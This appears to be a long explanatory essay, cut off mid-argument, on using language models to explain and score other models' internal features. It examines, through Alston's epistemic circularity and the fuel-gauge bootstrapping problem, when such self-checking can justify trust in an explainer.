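# Epistemic circularity and bootstrapping when language models validate explanations of other models' internals

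## How does one language model come to explain and grade another?

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary sentences, what the internal parts of another neural network respond to. Usually a language model grades the descriptions as well. The motive is partly safety, since a model's outputs may not show whether it relies on biased shortcuts or deceives its users. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the 2023 announcement that set the pattern for most later work, gives this reason for examining a model's internals.

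Using language models to explain and grade one another raises an old problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and the grounds for belief. If someone tests a fuel gauge by reading it a second time, their evidence for trusting the gauge comes from the gauge itself. Philosophers call this kind of defence epistemically circular. Whether the use of language models is circular in the same way depends on what each model supplies at each step.

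### Activations and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and then predicts the next token. An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that researchers record during this computation, and the subject model is the model they record from. Activations contain rich information about what the subject model is computing, but people cannot understand them in raw form, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

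Early automated work on language models tried to interpret one neuron at a time. A neuron is a single position in a layer's intermediate lists of numbers, and it counts as active on an input when its value there is positive. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, a problem that Feldhus and Kopf (2025) review in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. The standard account is that a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them, so no short description fits any single neuron.

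Sparse autoencoders are the usual remedy. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few ingredients drawn from a very large stock. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, slightly simplified, an activation $x$ becomes

$$x \approx b + f_1(x)\,d_1 + f_2(x)\,d_2 + \dots + f_M(x)\,d_M .$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, written as a list of numbers as long as $x$. The weight $f_i(x)$ is zero or positive and gives the strength of that direction in this activation, while $b$ is a constant. The number of directions $M$ is much larger than the length of $x$, but training penalises the network for using many at once, so nearly all the weights are zero on any given token. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents", to distinguish them from the concepts the subject model is supposed to represent.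 Most authors call them features, and "feature" is also a convenient word for any neuron or direction treated as a single thing to explain. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* gives a simple example in which the sentence "I like cats" activates a feature for words related to cats.

Training the autoencoder does not name its features. It yields a direction for each feature and a record of where the feature is active, and someone still has to work out what those places have in common. A person can do this for a few dozen features by reading examples. But the 2023 OpenAI project covered 307,200 neurons in one small model, GPT-2 XL, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) reports autoencoders with up to 34 million features, trained on a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. At ten minutes a feature, one person would need about 2,800 working years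 to describe 34 million features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of having a language model write the descriptions at 200 dollars per million features.

### The explain-and-score loop

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) set out the basic procedure, and later pipelines mostly vary its parts. Researchers first run the subject model alone over a large body of text, record where a feature is active and how strongly, and pick out some of the active passages. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 excerpts and kept the 20 with the strongest activations, according to Atkinson and Feucht in *Automated Interpretability* (2024). Paulo and colleagues collected activations over 10 million tokens and used 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature.

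A second model, the explainer, then receives the excerpts, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and is asked to describe briefly what the marked tokens share. Paulo and colleagues' prompt includes an example with "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" marked, and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

The explanation depends on which excerpts the explainer sees. When Paulo and colleagues supplied only the excerpts that activated one feature most strongly, the explainer described the feature as being about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. When they sampled the whole range of activations, the description also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, who was absent from the narrower sample.

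The scorer, also a language model, then receives the explanation and a set of texts without the recorded activations, and uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active. The explainer should not have seen these texts, since otherwise a list of its examples could pass for an explanation. Finally, a program compares the predictions with the activations recorded from the subject model and calculates an explanation score.

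Explaining and scoring are separate jobs, but the same model often does both. GPT-4 did both in the OpenAI project, as did Llama 3.1 70B in the main experiments of Paulo and colleagues. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini Flash for both by default and swapped in a different explainer for comparison.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is the original score. The scorer (or "simulator", in this role) predicts a strength for every token, commonly on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score is the correlation between predicted and recorded strengths. Write $a_t$ for the recorded activation at token $t$, $\hat a_t$ for the predicted one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar{\hat a}$ for their averages. The formula, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives as it stands in OpenAI's released code, is

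$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}},$$

where the sums run over all tokens of all the texts pooled together. The result lies between −1 and 1. Perfect agreement in pattern gives 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations give about 0.

A small invented case shows the formula at work. The research group EleutherAI discusses a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer writes only "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, and the scorer applies this to the text "Don't stop before the stop sign". Counting each word as one token, the numbers might be these:

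| Token | Recorded $a$ | Predicted $\hat a$ | $a-\bar a$ | $\hat a-\bar{\hat a}$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| stop | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| before | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| the | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| stop | 0 | 6 | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| sign | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

The recorded activations average 1 and the predictions average 2. The products of their deviations add up to 24, and the squared deviations add up to 30 and 48, so $r = 24/\sqrt{30 \times 48} \approx 0.63$. The correlation is below 1 only because the scorer wrongly predicted an activation on the second "stop". If the explainer had written "'stop' directly after 'don't' or 'won't'", the scorer might have predicted 9 on the first "stop" and 0 elsewhere, and the correlation would have been exactly 1. The difference between the predicted 9 and the recorded 6 wouldn't matter, because multiplying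 all the predictions by a positive number leaves a correlation unchanged.

If the text is instead "Please don't stop playing that song", the broad explanation scores a perfect 1, because the feature is active on the only "stop" in it. An explanation's recall is the share of active cases that it picks out, and its precision is the share of the cases it picks out that are active. EleutherAI objects that simulation favours recall, and so penalises broad explanations too little. The score also depends heavily on which texts are used. The usual practice is to mix passages where the feature is strongest with passages drawn at random, since a feature is inactive on almost all text and a purely random sample might contain no active cases.

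Detection asks for less. The scorer receives whole passages and answers yes or no: does this passage activate the feature, given the explanation? Paulo and colleagues introduced the method on the view that a good explanation should sort active passages from inactive ones, which matters more than getting strengths right when a feature is nearly always off. One common way to total the answers is balanced accuracy,

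$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac12\,\big(\text{share of active passages answered yes} + \text{share of inactive passages answered no}\big).$$

If the scorer, given the broad "stop" explanation, outputs yes for all 20 active passages and also for 5 of 20 inactive ones that mention a bus stop, its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.88. A scorer that always outputs yes gets 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues use a related measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen active passage above a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing also gives an AUC of 0.5.

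In fuzzing, the scorer answers the yes-or-no question about individual tokens. Each passage has some tokens marked, either the ones where the feature is active or the wrong ones, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In the toy text, a mark on the first "stop" is right and a mark on "before" is wrong. The broad explanation would lead the scorer to accept a mark on the second "stop" too.

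The same explanation can score well on one method and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues report a feature explained partly as "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" that scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. For fuzzing, the scorer has to tell a marked link from a marked non-link, which is easy, whereas simulation requires it to identify which part of the link activates the feature. Simulation is also the most expensive of the three methods. With Llama 70B as scorer and 100 passages per feature, they estimate that the cheaper variant of simulation costs $3,600 per 100,000 features, compared with $676 for fuzzing and $588 for detection, which helps explain why large projects have moved to the cheaper scores.

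### Verbalizers and agents

Two other arrangements do not use the fixed loop. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the first at Anthropic, in which a model called the verbalizer turns an activation directly into a paragraph of text, without example passages. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph alone. The pair scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Both models begin as copies of the subject model, and researchers train them together.

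The other arrangement gives the explaining model tools. An interpretability agent proposes an input, observes the resulting activations, revises its hypothesis and tries again. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early example, MAIA, which studies image models. To evaluate its explanations, one instance of GPT-4 writes prompts for test images and another picks the prompts that should activate the unit being explained most and least. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to explain a language model's features, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for both the explanations and the evaluations.

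### Source, reliability and justification

In epistemology, a source is anything whose outputs people believe, such as eyesight, memory, a fuel gauge, a newspaper or an explainer. A source is reliable if its outputs are mostly true in the conditions where people use it. A fuel gauge that reads correctly on level ground, for example, may be wrong on a hill. Similarly, an explainer could be reliable on features for topics and unreliable on features for spelling. Parkhamchuk and Payne found a feature that an automated pipeline had explained as detecting "short substrings", when the real pattern was tokens ending in the letter u, and they note that current models struggle to spot patterns at the level of characters.

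A person is justified in a belief when they have good grounds for thinking it true, even if it is false. A lucky guess is true but not justified. A driver whose gauge has been right for years is justified in believing it on the morning it sticks, though the reading is wrong.

Suppose a researcher reads that a feature is active on "stop" after "don't", and believes it. The researcher has not read the passages and, with millions of features, never will, but can cite the explanation score as evidence. That score is at most evidence about one explanation, while the explainer's reliability depends on how well it does across all the features and texts on which people use it. The score also depends on another language model. Feldhus and Kopf note that it is hard to know whether a high simulation score reflects a good description or the simulator's own skill at matching patterns. If the explainer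 and the scorer are the same model, or have similar training, a weakness in one, such as poor spelling, is likely to be present in the other. The recorded activations come from the subject model, and neither the explainer nor the scorer can change them, but it is not obvious how far this justifies trusting the explainer.

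## When is an argument for a source's reliability circular?

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, calls an argument circular whenever its user assumes the conclusion in trying to prove it. An argument that an explainer is reliable is therefore circular if the reasons given take that reliability for granted. People can assume a conclusion in more than one way, and some are worse than others.

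### Premise, rule and epistemic circularity

"The gauge is accurate, therefore the gauge is accurate" is a valid argument, because the conclusion cannot be false if the premise is true. It is also useless, because anyone entitled to believe the premise was already entitled to believe the conclusion. Alston calls this logical circularity. Epistemologists now mostly call it premise circularity, according to Goldman (2003) in *An Epistemological Approach to Argumentation*. The repetition is harder to notice in a long argument, where the premise may appear several steps before the conclusion or be worded differently.

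Rule circularity comes from a separate debate about whether anyone can justify induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. An argument needs premises and a rule that leads from them to its conclusion. Take the rule "If most observed Fs have been G, conclude that most Fs are G." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out the obvious defence of this rule, which is that most inferences by the rule have been successful, therefore most inferences by the rule are successful. The premise concerns only past inferences, so the conclusion is not among the premises. But the step from past inferences to inferences in general applies the rule itself.

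R. B. Braithwaite described this kind of circularity in 1953, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*. According to *Is Epistemic Circularity Vicious?*, a chapter of Larry Sanger's doctoral dissertation (2000), Braithwaite called it "implicit circularity" and thought it far from obvious that anything was wrong with it. James Van Cleve, David Papineau and Stathis Psillos later used arguments of the same kind, and "rule circularity" is now the usual label.

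Van Cleve's defence is that a reasoner's rule must be reliable, but the reasoner need not know beforehand that it is. Another defence points out that deduction has the same problem. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue, a Tortoise accepts that p, and that p implies q, but refuses to conclude that q. Achilles adds the premise "if p, and p implies q, then q". The Tortoise accepts that too but still refuses to conclude that q, and no further premise helps. A rule this fundamental has nothing more basic to support it, so perhaps it is unreasonable to ask for a defence that does not use the rule.

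The standard objection is that bad rules can support themselves in the same way. Counterinduction is the rule of concluding that most As are not B when most observed As have been B. It has nearly always failed, so by counterinduction it will mostly succeed. Papineau accepts this and replies that a rule-circular argument is only a consistency check and cannot persuade a sceptic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the condition that such an argument is acceptable only where there is no specific reason to doubt the rule. Counterinduction fails this condition because it has a long record of false conclusions.

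Epistemic circularity, Alston's subject, concerns where an argument's premises come from. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva, 2016) gives the most exact definition. An argument that a source X is reliable is epistemically circular for a person S if S believes at least one premise as a result of using X, and would not have been justified in believing it otherwise. The definition refers to a person because the same argument can be circular for one person and not for another. For example, two researchers might each cite a list of correct explanations to argue that an explainer is reliable. If one checked the list against the recorded activations and the other relied on the explainer itself to judge the explanations correct, only the second researcher's argument is circular.

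### Alston's track-record argument

Alston's main example is sense perception. The simplest way to support its reliability is to point to a record of success:

1. At time 1, S formed the perceptual belief that p₁, and p₁ is true.
2. At time 2, S formed the perceptual belief that p₂, and p₂ is true.
3. And so on, through a large and carefully chosen sample.
4. Therefore, sense experience is a reliable source of belief.

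Suppose that 97% of the beliefs in the sample turn out to be true. None of the premises states the conclusion, and the step from the sample to perception in general is ordinary induction. The argument is circular because of the second half of each premise. If S believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, the obvious way to check is to look, which uses perception. Asking someone else to look also relies on perception, and so does using a camera, because someone has to look at the photograph.

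Less direct arguments for the reliability of perception also rely on perception. Alston imagines a science of ecology so exact that people could use it to calculate that the goldfinch is at the window, as astronomers calculated Neptune's position before anyone had seen it. But people would need observations to build that science, and further observations to apply it to this window. One might also argue that perception must be reliable because it lets people predict and control events, and because different observers agree. But people have to look to find out whether a prediction came true, and listen to other observers to find out whether they agree.

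Alston says that people who use the track-record argument assume its conclusion "in practice". They may never have asked whether perception is reliable, but they act as if it is by confidently forming beliefs from experience. If someone kept challenging an arguer's premises, the arguer would eventually have to appeal to the reliability of perception, and a person who truly doubted that reliability could not rationally accept the premises. Goldman says more simply that the arguer has to use the source but need not hold any belief about it.

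People have to make this assumption because of their situation, not because of the argument's logical form or the meaning of its premises. Alston notes that beings who could learn about goldfinches without using their senses could use the same premises without circularity.

### Why the circle need not prevent justification

One might expect Alston to conclude that the argument is worthless. He doesn't. He lists what it takes for a person to justify a belief by an argument:

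- A. The person is justified in believing the premises.
- B. The premises, if true, are a good reason to think the conclusion at least likely.
- C. The person is justified in believing that condition B holds. (Alston rejects this requirement, but accepts it for the sake of argument.)
- D. The inference is enough to give the conclusion justification, even if the conclusion had none before.

Epistemic circularity threatens D but not B, since the step from sample to generalisation is as good here as elsewhere. Suppose a person must already be justified in thinking perception reliable before they can be justified in believing that there is a goldfinch at the window. Then anyone who satisfies A is already justified in believing the conclusion before the argument begins, and the argument can add nothing. If every argument for the reliability of perception is circular, nobody could ever acquire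 the prior justification, and no perceptual belief would be justified.

So whether the track-record argument can justify its conclusion depends on what it takes to be justified in a perceptual belief. Alston suggests that a person is justified in believing p if they believe it because it appears to their senses that p and they have no overriding reason to the contrary. On this principle, they don't also need a justified belief that perception is reliable. They can therefore be justified in believing the argument's premises while only assuming its conclusion in practice, and the argument can then justify the conclusion for the first time.

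Whether the argument is premise-circular depends on the difference between being justified in a belief and justifying it by argument. The user of the argument need only be justified in believing its premises. If they also had to defend each premise by argument, they would have to cite the reliability of perception as a premise, which would make the argument premise-circular.

Alston gives a regress argument against requiring a justified belief in reliability. If experience is not enough without a justified belief that experience is a good guide, then by the same reasoning experience plus that belief is not enough without a further justified belief that the combination is a good guide, and so on without end. At some point it must be enough that a condition holds, whether or not one justifiably believes that it does. Alston asks why this should not apply to the first condition, that experience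 is a good guide.

The regress argument seems right, but it shows only that some source must be usable without prior evidence that it is reliable, not that every source is. Alston argues that the circularity does no harm if the other conditions hold, though he says he has not proved perception reliable. Many philosophers find even this too permissive. Jonathan Vogel objects that it would let a driver confirm that a fuel gauge is reliable merely by reading it, and Stewart Cohen argues that knowledge of reliability comes too easily unless a source yields knowledge only to those who know it is reliable.

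### What Alston concedes

An epistemically circular argument for the reliability of perception cannot persuade someone who rejects that reliability in practice as well as in words, because that person has no reason to accept the premises. The argument can at most take a person from relying on perception unreflectively to accepting explicitly that it is reliable. Alston thinks this has some value for a person in Descartes' position in the *Meditations*, who keeps using the senses while wondering whether it is rational to do so.

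The second concession concerns what Alston calls full reflective justification. A belief has it when someone has shown by argument that the belief is justified, that every premise of that argument is justified, and so on until no premise is left undefended. If S wants this for the belief that perception is reliable, S must show that the track-record premises are justified, such as the premise that there was a tree in front of S at noon. To do so, S cites the principle that beliefs based on sense experience are justified. S must defend that principle too, and Alston holds that such a principle is true only if the beliefs it covers are generally true. S therefore has to show that the belief in the reliability of perception is justified, which is what S set out to show, so the epistemic circularity becomes premise circularity within a few steps.

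Defending one source with evidence from a second only postpones the problem, because the second needs evidence too. People have a limited number of sources, so the chain soon reaches one that can be defended only from its own outputs, or returns to one already used. Alston concludes that no belief can have full reflective justification. He thinks this should humble philosophers but denies that it supports scepticism, since people can have justified beliefs without having demonstrated all of them at once. They can support any particular belief as firmly as they like, but not along with everything used to support it.

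The third concession is the most damaging for anyone who seriously wants to use a circular argument. In a 1993 book quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston observes that a crystal-ball gazer could use the same defence. If crystal-gazing is reliable, then its track record, as determined by crystal-gazing, can show that it is. Alston writes that offering such an argument is offering "a stone instead of bread". People who ask whether a source is reliable want to separate the sources they can trust from those they can't, and an argument that is equally available to all sources doesn't do that.

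This need not be a retraction of the earlier view, because the encyclopedia distinguishes two senses of showing. In the first, a person shows something by having a good argument with justified premises, and a circular argument can meet this standard if the source is in fact reliable. In the second, a person shows something to an audience, who must be able to accept the premises. A circular argument fails here if the audience doubts the source.

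Alston later decided that he had overreacted. According to *Is Epistemic Circularity Vicious?*, he thought that perception, unlike crystal-gazing, offers "significant self-support". Through perception we learn how eyes and ears work, which helps explain when and why the senses are accurate. Crystal-gazing may provide nothing comparable. But the information about eyes and ears is also perceptual, so perception differs only in having richer outputs, and rich outputs can still be false. Self-support would be an especially weak test for language models, because a model trained on the interpretability literature can produce a detailed account of how language models explain features, whether or not its own explanations are any good.

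Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, presents these difficulties as a dilemma. If little is required to be justified in believing the premises of a circular argument, the argument either works for any source or makes a source's reliability trivial to establish. If evidence is required, the argument becomes logically circular. Alston's principle about perceptual beliefs requires little, and his crystal ball example illustrates the result.

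### What the view costs

Lynch and Silva think Alston's position has more serious drawbacks than he realised, and they argue for this with a story about Susan and Sally. Susan forms perceptual beliefs as most people do. When Sally has the experience of seeing a lake, she concludes that there is no lake and that she is inside a computer simulation. But she always acts as if there were a lake, so she gets along well enough. When the two talk, they see that their methods cannot both be reliable.

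Susan has read Alston, so she constructs a track-record argument for her own method. Then she realises that Sally could construct one for Sally's method too, using that method's verdicts. This troubles her, and she suspends judgement about whether her perception is reliable.

It is hard to blame Susan for suspending judgement about whether her perception is reliable. Yet if Alston is right, her argument gives her justification for believing that it is, and since she understands his reasoning, she justifiably believes that she has this justification. Lynch and Silva hold that a justified belief is always blameless, and that nobody can blamelessly believe "I have justification for p" while suspending judgement about p, which they regard as a kind of hypocrisy. So Susan is blameless in each attitude, but cannot be blameless in holding both. One of the assumptions must be false. Lynch and Silva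 do not insist that it is Alston's, but they find the others plausible, so keeping his view means giving up an assumption that looks true.

A defender of circular arguments could say, roughly as Michael Bergmann does, that such an argument stops working once its user doubts the source. Lynch and Silva reply that Susan learned very little from meeting Sally, because any reflective person can work out that if a rival method giving contrary results were reliable, their own would not be. If that thought is enough to require suspending judgement, circular arguments are useless to nearly everyone sophisticated enough to want one. This reply is not decisive, since meeting an actual rival may matter more than imagining one. Even so, the defence limits circular arguments to people who do not yet doubt the source, and who therefore have the least use for them.

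If only circular arguments can support the most basic principles about what to trust, a person challenged on one of them cannot offer a reason that the challenger could recognise as one. Lynch and Silva think this should disturb anyone who believes that citizens owe each other reasons, at least where practical decisions depend on such principles.

Like Susan and Sally, two explainers could easily describe the same feature differently while each has a perfect record by its own verdicts. If interpretability researchers could run the subject model on new text and see which description fits, they would do that rather than accept either record or suspend judgement, but Susan has no such test.

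### Is an explainer a basic source?

Alston calls sources like Susan's "basic", meaning that any otherwise cogent argument for their reliability will use premises drawn from the source itself. He thinks it plausible that sense perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are basic, but he does not claim to have proved this for any of them, and he leaves open that someone may find a non-circular argument for the reliability of perception.

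An explainer does not seem to be a basic source. To test the explanation that a feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a person can write twenty new sentences, some with "don't stop" and some with "bus stop", run the subject model on them and read off the activations. They can do the same for a random sample of a few hundred explanations and count how many are right. The resulting argument for the explainer's reliability relies on eyesight, memory, induction and the recording software, but none of its premises come from the explainer. One cogent argument of this kind is enough to show that a source is not basic.

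This changes how one should judge a circular argument. Circularity may be unavoidable with perception, and Alston is lenient partly for that reason. If people had to show that perception is reliable before trusting it, they would have no justified perceptual beliefs. If researchers had to do the same for an explainer, they would lose some time and money but could keep their other beliefs. An explainer also doesn't become a basic source just because checking every explanation is expensive, since checking a well-chosen sample can provide evidence of its reliability.

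Whether an argument is circular also depends on how broadly the source is defined. Alston points out that a single belief about a tree comes from looking at trees, from vision, and from sense experience in general, and that these may differ in reliability. A second language model that checks the first is a different source if the source is defined as "this explainer", but the same source if it is defined as "language models reading excerpts". On the broader definition, using the second model is like checking one person's sighting of a goldfinch by asking someone else to look, which still relies on vision. If the only evidence for each model's reliability comes from the other model, the argument is circular even if the two count as different sources.

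An explainer may also make claims that are harder to test than "this feature is active on 'stop'". For example, a verbalizer might describe what the subject model is planning to write, and it is less clear which recorded numbers would count against that description. For such claims, the explainer could be close to basic in practice until someone devises a test.

### Three arguments for trusting an explainer

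The differences between the kinds of circularity are easiest to see in arguments with nearly the same conclusion. The first is premise-circular:

1. The explainer's descriptions are mostly true.
2. The explainer wrote descriptions of these 500 features.
3. So most of these 500 descriptions are true.
4. So the explainer's descriptions are mostly true.

The circularity is obvious when the argument is written out this way, because line 4 repeats line 1. It is harder to notice when line 1 is a decision, made early in a project, to treat the explainer's descriptions as the correct answers in a test set, and line 4 is the accuracy that someone later reports from that test set. Either way, the argument gives no support to its conclusion under any theory of justification.

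The second argument is rule-circular. Suppose the explainer sees only the excerpts on which a feature is most strongly active, and describes the whole feature from those. It then follows the rule "what holds of the most prominent cases holds of the rest". A researcher defends the practice as follows:

1. For the 50 most strongly active features, descriptions written by this rule are true of all the recorded activations.
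2. So, for features in general, descriptions written by this rule are true.

The researcher can establish line 1 by reading the records, without using the explainer, so the argument need not be epistemically circular. The fault is in the step to line 2, which generalizes from the most prominent features to all features and so uses the rule it is meant to support. The excuses that may work for induction don't work here. This rule is not fundamental, since the researcher can test it by drawing features at random. There is also a specific reason to doubt it, because the explainer that saw only the strongest excerpts missed Buffy.

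The third argument is epistemically circular, and has the same form as Alston's:

1. The explainer described feature 1 as active on "stop" after "don't", and feature 1 is active on "stop" after "don't".
2. The explainer described feature 2 as active on idioms with positive sentiment, and feature 2 is active on idioms with positive sentiment.
3. And so on, for 500 features.
4. So the explainer's descriptions are mostly true.

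The form of this argument is fine. If the user has checked the second half of each premise against the recorded activations, the argument provides ordinary evidence that the explainer is reliable. It is circular if the user believes the second halves only because the explainer supplied them, since the explainer would then score 500 out of 500 however bad it was. Running the explainer twice and comparing the results could reveal some failures, but an explainer that mistakes the letter-u feature for "short substrings" on both runs will still be counted as correct.

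On Alston's account, even this argument could justify its conclusion if the explainer is in fact reliable and people can be justified in believing its descriptions without prior evidence of its reliability. The second condition is hard to accept when anyone can test the explainer. If people need prior evidence, it has to come from another source, and a researcher who has that evidence doesn't need the circular argument.

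## Why can a gauge not establish its own reliability?

On Alston's view, a source's own outputs can justify the belief that it is reliable, provided that it is reliable and that people don't need evidence of its reliability before using it. Jonathan Vogel used the example of a fuel gauge in 2000 to argue that any theory with this result must be wrong. Nearly everyone agrees that something goes wrong in the example, but philosophers still disagree about what.

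### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge. She doesn't know that it is reliable and has no evidence either way. In the version given by Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, she also can't see into the tank or remember when she last filled it, so the gauge is her only source of information about the fuel. She believes whatever it reads. Melchior, in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, quotes Vogel's summary of her reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

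1. Roxanne knows that the tank is full at time 1. (She gets this from the gauge, which is reliable.)
2. She knows that the gauge reads "F" at time 1. (She can see it.)
3. So she knows that the gauge reads "F" and the tank is full.
4. So she knows that the gauge reads accurately at time 1.
5. She repeats this on many other occasions, with whatever the gauge then reads.
6. So, by induction, she knows that the gauge is reliable.

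Vogel calls this procedure bootstrapping. He uses it to argue against reliabilism, the family of theories on which a belief is knowledge, or is justified, because a reliable process produced it. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, states a simple version: a belief is justified if and only if it results from a highly reliable process and the believer has no defeater for it. A defeater is a reason that cancels a justification, such as learning that the gauge was recalled. Each of Roxanne's steps seems to pass this test, since the gauge, her eyesight, deduction and induction are all reliable. A reliabilist therefore has to say that she comes to know that her gauge is reliable, although she never checked the tank with a dipstick. Vogel thinks this is plainly false, so he rejects reliabilism.

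The clause about defeaters doesn't help the reliabilist, because Roxanne only lacks a reason to trust the gauge and has no reason to distrust it. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, points out that counting this lack as a defeater would go against the spirit of reliabilism, which was meant to let people know things without first checking their sources.

A better reply is that bootstrapping is an unreliable process. People could use it on broken gauges as easily as on working ones, and it would often lead them to false conclusions. Vogel made three objections to this reply. First, any piece of reasoning belongs to many types, some reliable and some not, so the reliabilist can't just choose the type that gives the desired verdict. Second, reliabilists need circular reasoning to answer the sceptic, and the ability to answer the sceptic was a large part of their theory's appeal. Third, every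 step in Roxanne's reasoning is reliable, so it is unclear what makes the whole process unreliable.

Briesen argues that the first two objections fail. Reliabilists already have to say which type of process matters. When someone recognises a maple from her office, her process is reliable if its type is "seeing a tree through a window" and unreliable if its type is "classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction". To resist the sceptical claim that no belief about the outside world is justified, reliabilists need only deny that justification always requires evidence. They need circular reasoning only to show that such beliefs are justified, and Briesen thinks they don't have to show this. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on a principled way of sorting processes into types, which nobody has yet supplied. Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, likewise blames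 too crude an understanding of "reliable". Most of the proposals below try to answer Vogel's remaining objection, about where the fault lies.

(Statisticians use "bootstrap" for something unrelated. As Carnegie Mellon University's *The Bootstrap* (2024) explains, their method simulates new data to estimate how much a result would vary from sample to sample. A researcher who puts bootstrapped error bars on an explanation score is not reasoning like Roxanne.)

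### Cohen's principle and the red table

Stewart Cohen showed that the problem arises not only for reliabilism but for any theory that rejects a principle he calls KR: a source can give a person knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. If KR is false, people can have what Cohen calls basic knowledge, which they get from a source before they know it is reliable. McBride (2017), in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, lists Alston, Goldman, Nozick, Pryor and Sosa among the many philosophers who reject KR in some form. Some of them think knowledge depends on evidence, not on reliable processes, but they face the same problem if they allow evidence to give knowledge to someone who doesn't know it is a good guide.

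Cohen describes two ways of turning basic knowledge into knowledge that seems too easy. Bootstrapping is one. The other needs only a single output and a little deduction. Cohen's son wants a red table, and in the shop he worries that the table in front of them might be white with red lights shining on it. His father replies:

1. The table looks red.
2. So the table is red.
3. If the table is red, it is not white with red lights shining on it.
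4. So it is not white with red lights shining on it.

The son should not be satisfied. But if the father has basic knowledge that the table is red, he seems able to deduce, and so know, that it isn't a white table under red lights, without looking at the lights. Cohen adds that any evidence about how often shops use red lighting would then be irrelevant to whether the father knows this, which is a strange result. The same reasoning works for testimony. If Danny tells someone that he has a red table in his office, the listener can deduce that Danny isn't saying so falsely.

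Peter Klein objected that we learn very little about the source from such conclusions. For example, "It is not the case that the thermometer reads 73 and the temperature is not 73" is true whenever the temperature is 73, however the thermometer works. Melchior answers by adding the premise that the thermometer does read 73, which the user can learn by looking. The user can then deduce that the thermometer reads 73 and that this reading is true, which is a claim about the thermometer's accuracy.

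Keeping basic knowledge but blocking the deduction would conflict with closure, the principle that someone who knows p, and knows that p entails q, also knows q or can come to know it by deduction. Most philosophers accept some version of this principle. Without it, the father could know that the table is red, and know that a red table isn't a white one under red lights, but not know that this table isn't a white one under red lights. Melchior concludes that everyone must accept easy knowledge, failures of closure, or scepticism. Jackson, in *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge*, thinks that the problem is about which belief has to be supported before which, rather than about reliability or closure. That seems right about the table, since the son's complaint is that his father needed some reason to discount red lights before he could rely on the colour he saw.

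### Too easy or impossible

As Cohen words it, KR is too weak to rule out bootstrapping. It requires Roxanne to know that the gauge is reliable if she is to learn about the fuel from it, but doesn't require her to know this first. Some philosophers hold that beliefs become knowledge together, once they fit well enough into a coherent whole. They can accept KR and still let Roxanne acquire both pieces of knowledge at the moment she finishes bootstrapping, through the same easy reasoning as before.

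The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore considers a stronger KR, on which people must know that a source is reliable before, and independently of, gaining any knowledge from it. This rules out bootstrapping, but it also threatens to rule out knowledge from any source, because people would have to establish each source's reliability with another source and, as Alston noted, they soon run out of sources. This leads to the ancient problem of the criterion, in which people need a good test of truth to know what is true, but can't find such a test without already knowing what is true.

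The dilemma is real for perception and memory but much less serious for a gauge, because Roxanne can check its readings with a dipstick. A philosopher can apply the stronger KR to instruments without applying it to eyesight, but should explain why they treat the two differently.

### Asking the explainer about its own labels

Both routes are available to someone who uses a language model to explain features. Suppose an explainer labels a feature "active only on 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'". A user named Nina wants to check the label. She gives the same explainer the same excerpts, asks it what the feature is, and takes the reply as the correct answer. She can then reason from a single label:

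1. The feature is active only on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". (The explainer has just given this answer.)
2. The label describes the feature in this way. (Nina has read the label.)
3. So the label is correct.
4. So the feature isn't really active on all negated commands, such as "don't go", with a label that is too narrow.

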